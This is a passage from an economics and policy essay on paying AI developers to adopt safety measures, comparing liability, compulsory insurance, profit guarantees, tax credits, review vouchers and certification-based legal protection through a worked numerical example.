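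In the invented example, suppose a year without profit would close the company, and its owners expect later profits worth $147 million. The safer version raises the chance of such a year from 2% to 10%, so adopting it would also cost the owners nearly $12 million in expected later profits. A risk-neutral developer would then need about $18.9 million to adopt it, the same amount as the developer with r(p) = p² that considers only this year. A designer can't tell from the size of the payment requested which of the two a developer is. A loan to cover one bad year would remove most of the problem for the developer worried about survival.

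Evidence from other industries supports part of this account. Trout cites studies in which firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more injuries at work. The evidence from AI is less direct. Trout cites reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release, and notes that OpenAI disbanded its team working on control of future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. This evidence suggests that developers invest too little in safety, but a wish for profit, indifference to external harm and fear of rivals could explain it at least as well as risk aversion.

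No study that Trout cites measures the risk attitudes of the people who run AI companies. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, although that company did not fund the research. Still, neither the theory nor the evidence gives a designer much reason to assume that a large AI developer is risk-averse. The risk part of the payment to these companies should be zero until someone produces evidence that they are.

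### Developers that might resemble the clinician

Risk aversion is most plausible as an explanation when the firm is small. A company of 20 people might sell an AI system to just three hospitals, and its founder might have put their savings into it. If a new filter could please two of the hospitals but drive away the third, the founder might refuse it even if it raised the company's average profit, because the company has no other products or customers to make up for a bad result. A large developer could try the filter on part of its business and withdraw it if customers left.

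Regulated customers could add to this caution. If a hospital or bank has to approve each new version of a system, the developer risks losing a sale whenever it changes something, even if the change is an improvement. But these customers often want safer products. Trout argues that unreliable answers keep AI out of much high-stakes work, such as the core activities of banks, so a developer that fixed them would gain a large advantage. Developers may therefore need no subsidy to adopt measures that protect their customers, but customers have less reason to pay for measures that protect strangers.

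Fear of lawsuits can also work in either direction. It encourages developers to prevent harm but may discourage them from looking for it, because a test that reveals a dangerous fault creates a record that victims could later use in court. A cautious legal department might therefore oppose the test but support a filter.

Some developers adopt safety measures without a subsidy. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks, and that most such efforts remained voluntary. Several companies also added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers may make these decisions out of concern for the public, concern for their reputation or fear of lawsuits. Whatever the reason, the decisions count against the idea that caution usually makes developers refuse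 safety measures.

A small firm may meet both conditions under which risk aversion blocks a safety measure. Its owner can't spread the risk to its income, and the firm can't pay for a large disaster. Smith's method suits such a firm better than it suits the largest developers, which build the most powerful systems and so may create more of the catastrophic risk.

### Which developers could pay for a disaster

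Liability can change a developer's choice only if the developer has enough to lose. In the example, a developer with assets of $300 million is judgment-proof, because it could not pay the full $2 billion. If it is risk-neutral, it would value releasing now at 88.2 − 0.02 × 300 = $82.2 million and the safer version at 81 − 0.005 × 300 = $79.5 million. It would therefore release now even if the law made it liable for the full loss.

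A firm close to bankruptcy may spend more freely on precautions, because some of the money would go to victims anyway if a disaster happened. Trout reports that this matters less for rare disasters, since the firm will probably keep the money if it doesn't spend it.

To find out which AI companies were judgment-proof, Trout asked whether each could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Most start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might survive only if investors gave them more money. At the time, Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion and had revenue of about $2 billion a year.

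Those figures are now badly out of date. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, so a $20 billion bill would have taken about 15% of its money. EconoTimes reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz attributes this to an accounting effect of its rising share value and puts its cash flow for the period at $3.9 billion. The start-up xAI now belongs to SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so xAI's own accounts no longer show how much money it can draw on.

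Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times what it had on hand. If the company failed, its suppliers could compete with victims for whatever was left. Its money is small compared with the cost of the worst disasters it describes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The richest developers are no longer judgment-proof for a $2 billion incident like the one in the example, but any developer would be for a large enough catastrophe.

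Trout had argued in earlier work that the industry's main problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that developers have too little money to pay the damages they could owe. Trout was later surprised to conclude that competition and overconfidence probably matter more. Part of the argument is Trout's guess that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That guess is weak evidence, but developers have grown wealthier since then, which supports the conclusion for moderately large incidents.

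### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability is the simplest remedy for external harm when the developer is rich and judges its risks accurately. It requires no estimate of the developer's risk aversion and no money from taxpayers, and it lets the developer choose whichever precaution costs it least.

The type of liability matters, however. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by what the rest of the industry does. If most developers release without the extra testing, the developer in the example might owe nothing after an incident. Strict liability makes the developer pay whether or not it was careless. Trout prefers clearer and stricter rules partly because they leave less to argue about in court, so a company gains more from preventing harm than from hiding evidence. Neither rule works well when victims can't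 show which company caused their loss.

Compulsory insurance can influence a developer that liability can't. An insurer that accurately judged the risks in the example would charge at least $40 million a year to cover releasing now and $10 million to cover the safer version. The developer with only $300 million in assets would have to pay the premium before any incident. If it is risk-neutral, releasing now would be worth $48.2 million to it and the safer version $71 million, the same values as under full liability.

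Insurance could also help with overconfidence and short-sighted management. The insurer bases the premium on its own estimate of the risk, so a founder's optimism doesn't lower the premium. A manager who expects to leave before any lawsuit still has to pay this year's premium.

Insurance weakens a risk-averse developer's preference for the safer version, because it removes the fear of a huge bill. With r(p) = p² and the same premiums, releasing now is worth 86.4 − 40 = $46.4 million and the safer version is worth 67.5 − 10 = $57.5 million. The developer prefers the safer version by $11.1 million, compared with $40 million under full liability without insurance.

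That preference also depends on the insurer noticing the safety measure. If the insurer could verify only half of the reduction in risk and cut the premium by $15 million instead of $30 million, a risk-neutral developer would still adopt the safer version, but the developer with r(p) = p² would not. If the premium were the same for both versions, neither developer would adopt the safer one. Trout notes that two US government schemes, for terrorism and nuclear accidents, charged roughly flat rates, and that there is evidence that the terrorism scheme encouraged insurers to be careless.

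Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement for a few of the most advanced developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from a financially strong insurer. The insurer could not be a subsidiary that insures only the developer, since it would probably share the developer's view of the risk. A requirement for small policies covering many everyday harms would do less, because insurers could wait for claims instead of studying the dangers in advance.

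Such cover may be hard to find. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of that amount a year, but would probably refuse to go far beyond $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million, more than the developer in the example could earn from either version. The developer would then release neither, although society would be better off with either one than with none. Trout would prefer an insurer owned by the AI developers, which would return any surplus to them. If they failed to create one, the government could require insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

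The model for this is the American nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners created a body to inspect one another's plants. Their jointly owned insurer made membership a condition of insurance, and it also uses the inspections to set premiums. But the plants had liability insurance from another company before the accident, so insurance alone had not prevented it. As Trout acknowledges, nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without that earlier insurance.

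The evidence that monitoring by insurers can change behaviour is clearer in everyday settings. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer track them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. But car insurers can learn from millions of journeys, while an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost no past claims to learn from.

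The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could compare the risks of different AI companies, given their difficulties with cyberattacks. Trout replies that an insurer can insist on particular precautions without being able to price them, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to use more than a password to log in. An insurer could refuse to cover a model until the developer added a filter. The insurer would still have to know that the filter worked, as would a government before paying for one.

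## Choosing between flat payments, guarantees and regulatory credits

A government that has decided to pay a developer must still choose a form of payment. It could hand over a fixed sum, guarantee a minimum profit or cut the developer's taxes. It could also offer something other than money, such as a faster review or protection from lawsuits. The form affects how much the government must spend to persuade a risk-averse developer to adopt a safer system, because money is worth most to such a developer when things go badly.

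### What a profit guarantee costs

With r(p) = p², the developer in the invented example needs a flat payment of $18.9 million to choose the safer version. Suppose the government instead promises that the safer version will earn at least a minimum of f, and pays the difference if it earns less. The developer then gets f at worst and, if sales are strong, $100 million. The guarantee is just large enough when this is worth as much as releasing now:

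f + (100 − f) × 0.6² = 86.4

The solution is a floor of $78.8 million. The government pays nothing if sales are strong, $8.8 million if they are weak and $78.8 million if the model makes no profit:

average cost = 0.3 × 8.8 + 0.1 × 78.8 = $10.5 million

With a guarantee, the government can persuade the same developer for $8.4 million less, because the guarantee pays out only in outcomes that the developer overweights. A dollar promised in case the model makes no profit costs the government 10 cents on average, but the developer gives that outcome a weight of 0.19, so the promise is worth 19 cents to it. A dollar promised in case of weak sales costs 30 cents and is worth 45. A dollar promised in case of strong sales costs 60 cents and is worth only 36, and most of the average cost of a flat payment comes from that outcome. No other payment schedule would persuade this developer for less than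 the guarantee.

The saving depends on how risk-averse the developer is (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Weighting function | Flat payment | Average cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| p (risk-neutral) | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| p^1.2 | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| p² | 18.9 | 10.5 |
| p³ | 27.2 | 11.2 |

A guarantee saves nothing if the developer is risk-neutral, but its cost depends much less on the developer's weighting function than the cost of a flat payment does. This helps a government that can't observe the function. A floor of $81 million, costing $11.4 million on average, would persuade a developer with any function of the form p^k where k is 1 or more. A flat payment large enough to persuade a developer with p³ would give a risk-neutral one $20 million more than it needs.

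The guarantee also benefits society more than the flat payment does. If the developer's risk aversion is a real cost, society's final gain rises from $5.4 million with the flat payment to about $16.3 million with the guarantee. This is because the government takes on much of the risk, which it can spread over many taxpayers, and needs to raise less tax. If the risk aversion is only a bias, the gain rises from $17.1 million to $19.6 million.

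The guarantee's main drawback is that the developer has no reason to spend money on avoiding failure, because it earns the same from a failed product as from a weak one. Suppose that dropping a $2 million marketing campaign would raise the chance of failure by five percentage points and lower the chance of weak sales by the same amount. Without the guarantee, the campaign brings in $3.5 million on average, which is more than it costs. With the guarantee, it brings the developer nothing, and dropping it raises the government's average cost from $10.5 million to $14 million. A company with many products could also charge shared costs to the guaranteed model to make its profit look lower than it was. Covering only part of any shortfall would limit both problems, although the developer would then need a higher floor.

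A second problem, which is easier to fix, is that a simple floor would pay out after an incident. A developer whose model had caused $2 billion of harm would collect $78.8 million from the government. If the contract excludes incidents, the floor has to rise to $80.1 million and the average cost to $10.6 million. That small extra cost gives the developer a financial reason to prefer a commercial failure, which leaves it with $80.1 million, to an incident, which leaves it with nothing.

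Health economists have also considered moving risk in the other direction, from the payer to the seller. In *The Risk-Based Price*, Kirwin, Paulden and colleagues (2022) propose capping a technology's price so that the expected loss per patient from uncertainty about it is no more than the payer will tolerate. They argue that this encourages the seller to collect evidence once the product is in use. A guarantee weakens this incentive, because a developer with an assured profit gains less from finding out whether customers will accept its filter.

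### Evidence from hospitals and farms

For more than 20 years, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has paid hospitals extra to use some new technologies. It normally pays a fixed amount for each hospital stay, depending on the diagnosis, so a hospital that uses an expensive new device bears the extra cost. For some devices and drugs, Medicare makes an add-on payment for two or three years. This was originally half the cost of the technology or half the amount by which the cost of the stay exceeded the standard payment, whichever was less. For most technologies the share is now 65%. If a stay involving a $10,000 device costs $6,000 more than the standard payment, the hospital receives an extra $3,900 and still loses $2,100.

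Hernandez, Machacz and Robinson (2015) reviewed the scheme in *US Hospital Payment Adjustments for Innovative Technology Lag Behind Those in Germany, France, and Japan*. Medicare approved 19 of the 53 applications it received between 2001 and 2015. It paid out $201.7 million in fiscal years 2002 to 2013, 34% of what its officials had projected. Low spending could mean that the payments were too small to change many decisions, but hospitals may also have used the technologies without claiming the money. The spending total can't show how many hospitals adopted a technology because of the payment.

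The add-on formula leaves part of the cost with the adopter, so it works only if the adopter has some other reason to want the technology. A hospital may have one, because its doctors want to help their patients. The developer in the example gains nothing from preventing harm to strangers, so paying it half of its $7.2 million loss would not change its decision.

Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, compared cash with insurance in a trial among maize farmers in northern Ghana, who can lose much of a crop to drought. In the first year, they randomly assigned 502 households to receive a cash grant, free rainfall insurance, both or neither. The grants averaged about $420. Insured farmers spent about $266 (13%) more on their farms than uninsured ones, while cash alone made little difference to total spending. The farmers could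 apparently find money to invest, but hesitated to do so when they might lose it in one dry season.

This result supports offering a guarantee to a small developer that depends on one product, but it says little about a company with many.

The insurance in the trial paid according to rainfall rather than the farmer's own harvest, so insured farmers had as much reason as before to work hard. The equivalent for a developer would be a payment triggered by something outside its control, such as a rival releasing a better model during the three months of testing. But that payment would not help a developer whose customers disliked the filter. Karlan and colleagues found signs that farmers had a similar worry, that their crops could fail when the rainfall measurements triggered no payment.

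The insured farmers also made riskier choices about what and how to farm. In the invented example, taking more financial risk helps the public, because the safer version puts the developer's profits at more risk. A guarantee that covered all of a developer's products could just as easily encourage a reckless launch, so the contract should cover only the version with the safety measure.

When the researchers sold the insurance at a price equal to its average payout, 40–50% of farmers bought it. A government could likewise charge developers for their guarantees, but in the example this would not make the safer version more profitable than releasing now. The developer with r(p) = p² would be willing to pay $10.5 million for the guarantee, which is worth $18.9 million to it. The safer version would then be worth $75.9 million, up from $67.5 million but still less than the $86.4 million from releasing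 now.

### Tax credits for safety research

Proposals to pay AI developers for safety have mostly taken the form of tax credits, which reduce the tax a company owes. In March 2025, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed one in a short plan, *AI Security Tax Incentive*. A developer could claim 25% of its spending on research in eight areas, including security, alignment, privacy and fairness. It would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy on managing risks. The Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

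The group's example leaves the size of the subsidy unclear. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, imagines a developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25% credit on that spending should cut its tax bill by $10 million, but Haykel calls the $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, exempting $10 million of income saves only $2.1 million, which would cover about a twentieth of the research spending instead of a quarter.

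Neither form of the credit fits the invented example, because the safer version's $7.2 million cost to the developer comes from delay and lost customers, not research spending. If the developer could claim the credit for its research whichever version it released, the credit would not affect its choice. Even a credit limited to the safer version would require $28.8 million of qualifying research to be worth $7.2 million, or about $137 million if it only exempted income from tax.

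A research credit instead targets how a developer divides its staff and computing power between making models safer and making them more capable. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that a credit could shift that division even in a company with plenty of money. Arbel notes that OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team and reportedly gave it only 1–2%. The proposed credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades, but the act also gave each drug seven years without direct competition, so the credit may account for only some of those approvals.

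The US already has a general research tax credit, worth up to 20% of spending above a base amount, according to the Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. It applies to work that makes a model more capable as well as work that makes it safer. A special credit would have to be added to the general one to favour safety, as the advocacy group intends.

Most tax credits are non-refundable, so they can reduce a tax bill to zero but not below. A developer that makes a loss owes no corporate income tax, so the credit saves it nothing that year. American companies can save unused credits for up to 20 years, but at an interest rate of 10%, a $10 million credit used after five years is worth only $6.2 million today, and less if the company might close before then.

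For a risk-averse developer, a non-refundable credit is almost the reverse of a guarantee, since it pays in profitable years and is worth nothing in the others. Suppose the developer in the example has no other products and can't save the credit for a later year. It gives the 90% chance of making a profit a weight of 0.81, so the credit must be 18.9 / 0.81 = $23.4 million. The credit would cost the government an average of 0.9 × 23.4 = $21 million, more than the flat payment and twice as much as the guarantee. The developer would also need a tax bill large enough to use the whole credit.

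In a footnote, Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive a refundable credit or one they could sell. A refundable credit amounts to a flat payment. A sellable credit is similar, except that the profitable company buying it will want a discount. The existing research credit offers a limited alternative by letting small start-ups use it against their payroll taxes.

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) combines a research credit with incentives for buyers of safe products and with recapture, which would require developers of unsafe systems to return their tax benefits. According to Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft, the plan also included extra taxes on companies that created preventable dangers. The revenue would pay for independent safety research. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge what counts as safety work, and that companies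 could move abroad to avoid the penalties.

Requiring a developer to return a flat payment after an incident, known as recapture, only slightly raises the payment it needs. The developer with r(p) = p² would need $19.1 million instead of $18.9 million, because it is 99.5% likely to keep the money. Recapture keeps public money away from companies that cause serious harm, but it would deter them far less than liability for the harm itself. The $19.1 million is less than 1% of the $2 billion that the incident costs other people, and a developer that had already spent the money might be unable to return it.

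Congress has not adopted any of these plans. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted its credit included in the large tax and spending bill of 2025, reasoning that Republicans had almost no interest in new rules but might accept a financial incentive. The law Congress passed that July let companies deduct research costs immediately but contained no credit for AI safety.

Most of the tax proposals of 2026 would raise money from the technology industry rather than subsidise it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, and a plan by Senator Mark Kelly for a fund financed by technology firms. They also describe a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use. None of the proposals they list is a credit for safety work. Faivre and Cen point out that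 Congress can pass tax measures with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. This advantage also applies to credits.

The political argument for credits has also weakened. Arbel presented them in April 2026 as a way to make progress while Washington was hostile to regulation. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quoted a governance expert who saw support in both parties for safety requirements, perhaps including independent testing, and cited a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI.

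### Customers, contracts and prestige

A government can also pay a developer indirectly, through its customers. Arbel suggests a tax credit, for example 10% of the price, for people and businesses that use AI services with a safety certificate. The precedent is US tax relief for buyers of efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products. A buyers' credit could therefore influence foreign developers that an American research credit would not reach.

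It is an expensive way to persuade a risk-averse developer, however. A buyers' credit brings in most money when sales are already strong and nothing when the product fails. Suppose it raised the safer version's profit by the same percentage whether sales were strong or weak. A risk-neutral developer would need an increase of about 9%, and the developer with r(p) = p² would need 28%. The average costs, in millions of dollars, compare as follows:

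| Form of payment | When it pays | Risk-neutral developer | Developer with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit guarantee | When profit is below the floor | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Flat payment or refundable credit | Always | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Non-refundable credit | When there is a profit | 7.2 | 21.0 |
| Buyers' credit | Most when sales are strong | 7.2 | 22.7 |

The last row assumes that the developer can raise its prices enough to keep the whole credit. If competition forced it to leave half the credit with its customers, the government would pay twice as much for the same effect on the developer.

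A designer should assume that the largest companies are risk-neutral. For them, a guarantee would reduce their effort without saving money, and a flat payment for adopting the measure is simpler. A guarantee suits small firms better, partly because the accounts of a single product are easier to check.

Government contracts can work like either a buyers' credit or a guarantee. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give leading developers priority in federal purchasing. Priority is worth only the profit on the extra contracts, so a developer that keeps 20 cents of each dollar as profit would need $36 million of new business to make up a $7.2 million loss. A promise to buy a fixed amount would also protect the developer if private sales failed, as the US government's advance orders did for makers of Covid-19 vaccines. Taxpayers bear the cost if an agency ends up with a worse or more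 expensive product.

The charter would also reward developers with faster security clearances and "streamlined regulatory compliance", which could weaken existing safeguards. The public would lose nothing if this only reduced duplicated paperwork, but if it meant fewer checks, a developer would be allowed to be less careful in one area in return for being more careful in another.

Prestige awards cost the government least. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for safety research, modelled on the Baldrige award for well-run organisations. An official study put the Baldrige programme's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Arbel also cites a workplace-safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. But the scheme admits only workplaces with good safety records, so most of that difference could have existed before they joined. An award could please researchers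 and help a company recruit, but it is unlikely to persuade the company to delay a profitable launch.

### Faster reviews and tradable credits

A regulatory credit gives a developer something of value without a direct payment from the treasury. The best-known example is the priority review voucher. A company that gets approval in the United States for a drug against certain neglected or rare diseases can receive a voucher for faster review of another drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish this review in six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher on a product with much larger sales, or sell it.

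Selling a drug four months earlier can be very valuable. In a 2020 report, the US Government Accountability Office counted 31 vouchers awarded over the previous decade or so. Companies had sold 17 of them, for between about $67 million and $350 million. The few studies available had found that vouchers had little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies the office interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, though companies that benefit from a scheme have a reason to praise it. Only one called the vouchers pivotal.

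Critics object that vouchers can reward research that is already complete. In 2014, Knight Therapeutics received a voucher for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that doctors in other countries had used for more than ten years, and sold the voucher for $125 million. FDA officials also complained to the Government Accountability Office in 2016 that vouchers forced them to hurry reviews of drugs that didn't otherwise deserve priority. These reviews therefore take time from the regulator's other work and delay other companies' drugs.

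An AI voucher would have value only if developers needed permission to release their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block a model that failed its tests, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Suppose such a system existed and the developer in the example could earn a voucher by adopting the safer version. If the voucher let it release a later model a month earlier, and that model earned $90 million a year, the voucher would be worth about $7.5 million. That is just enough for a risk-neutral developer but far too little for the one with r(p) = p².

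The voucher could weaken another safeguard, depending on how it saves the month. Moving the developer to the front of a queue would harm only the developers behind it. Shortening the tests would be dangerous, because a developer that had been careful with one model would face less scrutiny of a different, risky one. The danger is greater because the developer would naturally use the voucher on its most valuable new model, which might also be its most capable.

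With tradable compliance credits, the money comes from other companies instead. Under some car regulations, a manufacturer that does better than the standard can sell its surplus to one that falls short. Tesla reported about $2.8 billion in revenue from such credits in 2024. The credits' value depends entirely on the underlying rule. In July 2025, Congress cut the penalty for missing the federal fuel-economy standard to zero, which removed most of the reason to buy credits under that standard.

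Suppose a rule required two similar AI developers to reduce expected harm by $15 million each. The developer in the example could reduce it by $30 million and sell half of that reduction as credits to its rival, which could then meet the rule without reducing any harm. The rival would pay any price below what it would cost to make the reduction itself. The total reduction would be the same on paper as if each developer had made its own, but it could be smaller in practice because criminals blocked by one developer's filter could switch to the other's unfiltered model. Pollution credits work best for gases that do the same damage wherever they are emitted, whereas the harm from AI misuse depends on which developers' models have filters.

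The regulator would also need a common unit of harm, which AI safety lacks. A credit earned by preventing fraud should not excuse a developer from guarding against biological weapons. Credit sales would move money between competitors, which could affect the race between them. Jensen (2023) found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often be harmful.

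### Protection from lawsuits

Lawmakers have given more attention to another reward, protection from liability for developers whose models pass an independent check. The main test of the idea was California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Its sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any lawsuit except one over intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity". The defence would have covered other companies as well as the developer. In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for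 its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not win damages for negligence from the company or the developer.

The committee also expected the defence to discourage further care. A developer with a certificate would have little reason to look for new dangers, and its customers might avoid looking so that nobody could accuse them of acting intentionally. Certifying bodies would compete for developers' business, which could tempt them to lower their standards. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, as did business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce.

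The value of such a defence depends on how much the developer would otherwise have to pay. If the developer in the example were fully liable for the $2 billion, it would choose the safer version anyway. A complete defence would then save it $10 million a year on average if it is risk-neutral, and about $20 million if it has r(p) = p². The public would get no extra safety, and victims would lose their compensation.

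When liability is weaker, the defence can change the decision. Suppose only the safer version could qualify for a certificate. A risk-neutral developer would then compare a profit of $81 million from the safer version with $88.2 million from the other version, minus 2% of the damages it would owe after an incident. It would adopt the safer version if those damages were above $360 million, compared with $480 million without the defence. For the developer with r(p) = p², the threshold would fall from about $640 million to about $480 million.

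Within these ranges, people at risk could gain from giving up their right to sue. Suppose a court would make a risk-neutral developer pay $400 million of the $2 billion in harm. Without the defence, the developer would release now, and victims would bear expected uncompensated harm of 0.02 × $1,600 million = $32 million. With the defence, it would release the safer version, and they would bear 0.005 × $2,000 million = $10 million, but anyone hurt would receive nothing. The calculation assumes that the certifying body can tell the two versions apart and that the developer stays just as careful after certification.

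At the committee's hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to a much weaker reward. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but a victim could rebut this with evidence. Victims in an ordinary negligence case already must prove the company was careless, so the change would have given developers little. Lawyers for consumers had argued that companies could already cite their compliance with good standards in court. The amendment kept more of the incentive to be careful but gave developers less reason to seek a certificate.

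The bill did not pass that year. Fathom told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that it would try again with a different kind of legal protection. By July 2026, SB 813 had become a plan for voluntary safety standards, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described no liability defence in it. It became law on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the final version and mentions neither a defence nor a presumption. The law gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to act on selecting and regulating the independent verifiers.

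California therefore kept the certificate but dropped the reward. The scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer may still want an assessment to reassure its customers or to show a court that it was careful. Arbel expects voluntary practices to influence what courts regard as reasonable care, which could make releasing a model without them more expensive, including for developers that never seek an assessment.

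Other states have taken up parts of the idea. Citizen Portal reported that a witness told an Ohio committee a draft bill there would give verified developers a presumption in court. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license the verifiers, and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature would also create a licence. Virginia ordered a study of the approach in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot.

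Compulsory audits would make a reward for certification harder to justify, because the government has no need to offer legal protection to developers for agreeing to an audit they must undergo anyway. The Illinois legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require checks by a licensed verifier twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. A developer that adopted a costly safety measure to earn protection under a state law might then lose that protection before anyone sued.

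## Checking that the payment is needed and buys added safety

A payment of $7.2 million would persuade a risk-neutral developer in the invented example to choose the safer version. If the developer would have chosen it anyway, taxpayers would get nothing for their money. They would pay too much if the developer had exaggerated its costs, and get little added safety if it installed a filter that stopped few attacks.

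### Paying for what would have happened anyway

Additionality is the part of the safety effort that would not have happened without the payment. A scheme can be worthwhile even if many of the developers it pays would have chosen the safer version anyway. The safer version avoids $30 million of expected harm, so a government that paid $7.2 million to every developer in this position would need the payment to change 24% of their decisions for the public to break even. At $18.9 million each, it would need to change 63%. Both percentages leave out the cost of raising taxes.

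Subsidy schemes often set a baseline, a level of effort that earns nothing, to try to avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway. The 25% tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the previous year's spending as its baseline, but the proposal does not specify whether a developer that passes this level earns credit on all of the year's spending or only on the increase. If the credit covers all spending, a developer that goes from $39 million to $40 million earns $10 million, so the public pays ten dollars for each extra dollar of research. If it covers only the increase, the developer earns $0.25 million. Haykel applies the 25% to all of an imaginary developer's $40 million, which suggests that the credit covers all spending, but also explains that the baseline rule is meant to avoid subsidising existing investment, which suggests that it covers only the increase.

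Both readings have problems. Under the generous reading, a developer that spends $40 million on research every year gets nothing, while one that alternates between $20 million and $60 million gets $15 million every second year, though both spend the same in total. Under the strict reading, an extra dollar of research earns 25 cents this year but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At an interest rate of 10%, the developer's net gain is only about 2 cents.

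Growth also makes last year's spending a weak baseline. If a developer's research budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion and safety spending stays at 4% of that budget, it rises from $40 million to $80 million. Even the strict credit would pay $10 million, although the developer's priorities hadn't changed. A baseline set as a share of the research budget would avoid this.

Evidence on ordinary research tax credits gives little reason to expect that paying the largest developers would lead them to do much that they wouldn't have done anyway. Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025), in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, used company records from 19 OECD countries to see how research spending changed when tax rules did. On average, a dollar of tax relief was associated with about 60 cents of extra research spending. Other estimates range from less than 10 cents to about $2.50.

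The average combines a strong response from small and medium-sized firms that did relatively little research with hardly any response from large, research-intensive firms. Those large firms were only 6% of the firms doing research but did more than half of the spending. An earlier OECD analysis, reported by VoxEU, found a similar pattern, with €1 of relief producing more than €1.40 of research in small firms and about €0.40 in large ones. Appelt and colleagues think the difference arises partly because small firms find it harder to borrow. A leading AI developer resembles the large, research-intensive firms that hardly responded.

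A credit for safety research might still do better than these results suggest if, as Arbel expects, it shifts staff from capability to safety within the same total budget. The OECD data can't show whether this happens, because they don't distinguish between kinds of research.

The clearest sign that a payment for a particular safety measure may be unnecessary is that the developer has already announced the measure, or that similar developers have adopted it without being paid. The credit's requirement to keep a public plan for managing risks would have failed this test from the start, since Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such plans. A government could refuse to pay for any measure a developer had adopted, promised or become legally obliged to adopt before the scheme was announced. It could also ask for launch plans written before that date. However, developers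 who expect a subsidy may delay safety measures to qualify, so the government should set the cut-off date before it starts consulting them.

### Developers that overstate their costs or their caution

Smith assumes the adopter's weighting function, and Green and colleagues similarly let an analyst assign the decision maker a level of risk aversion and try several values. Such assumptions are reasonable for exploring scenarios but risky once payments depend on them. In the invented example, a risk-neutral developer could claim at no cost to have r(p) = p³, and it would then collect $20 million more than it needed.

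Such a claim would be hard to check. Psychologists estimate a weighting function by asking one person to choose between many gambles. In a company, the board, the chief executive and the release team might all choose differently, and all of them would know which answers would bring in the most money. Past decisions are harder to fake, but a developer has few major launches, and outsiders don't know what odds it had in mind. An outsider who saw only a developer's refusal couldn't tell whether it was risk-averse or pessimistic about the odds. For example, a risk-neutral developer that put the safer version's chance of making nothing at 23% instead of 10% would need $18.9 million, the same amount as the developer with r(p) = p².

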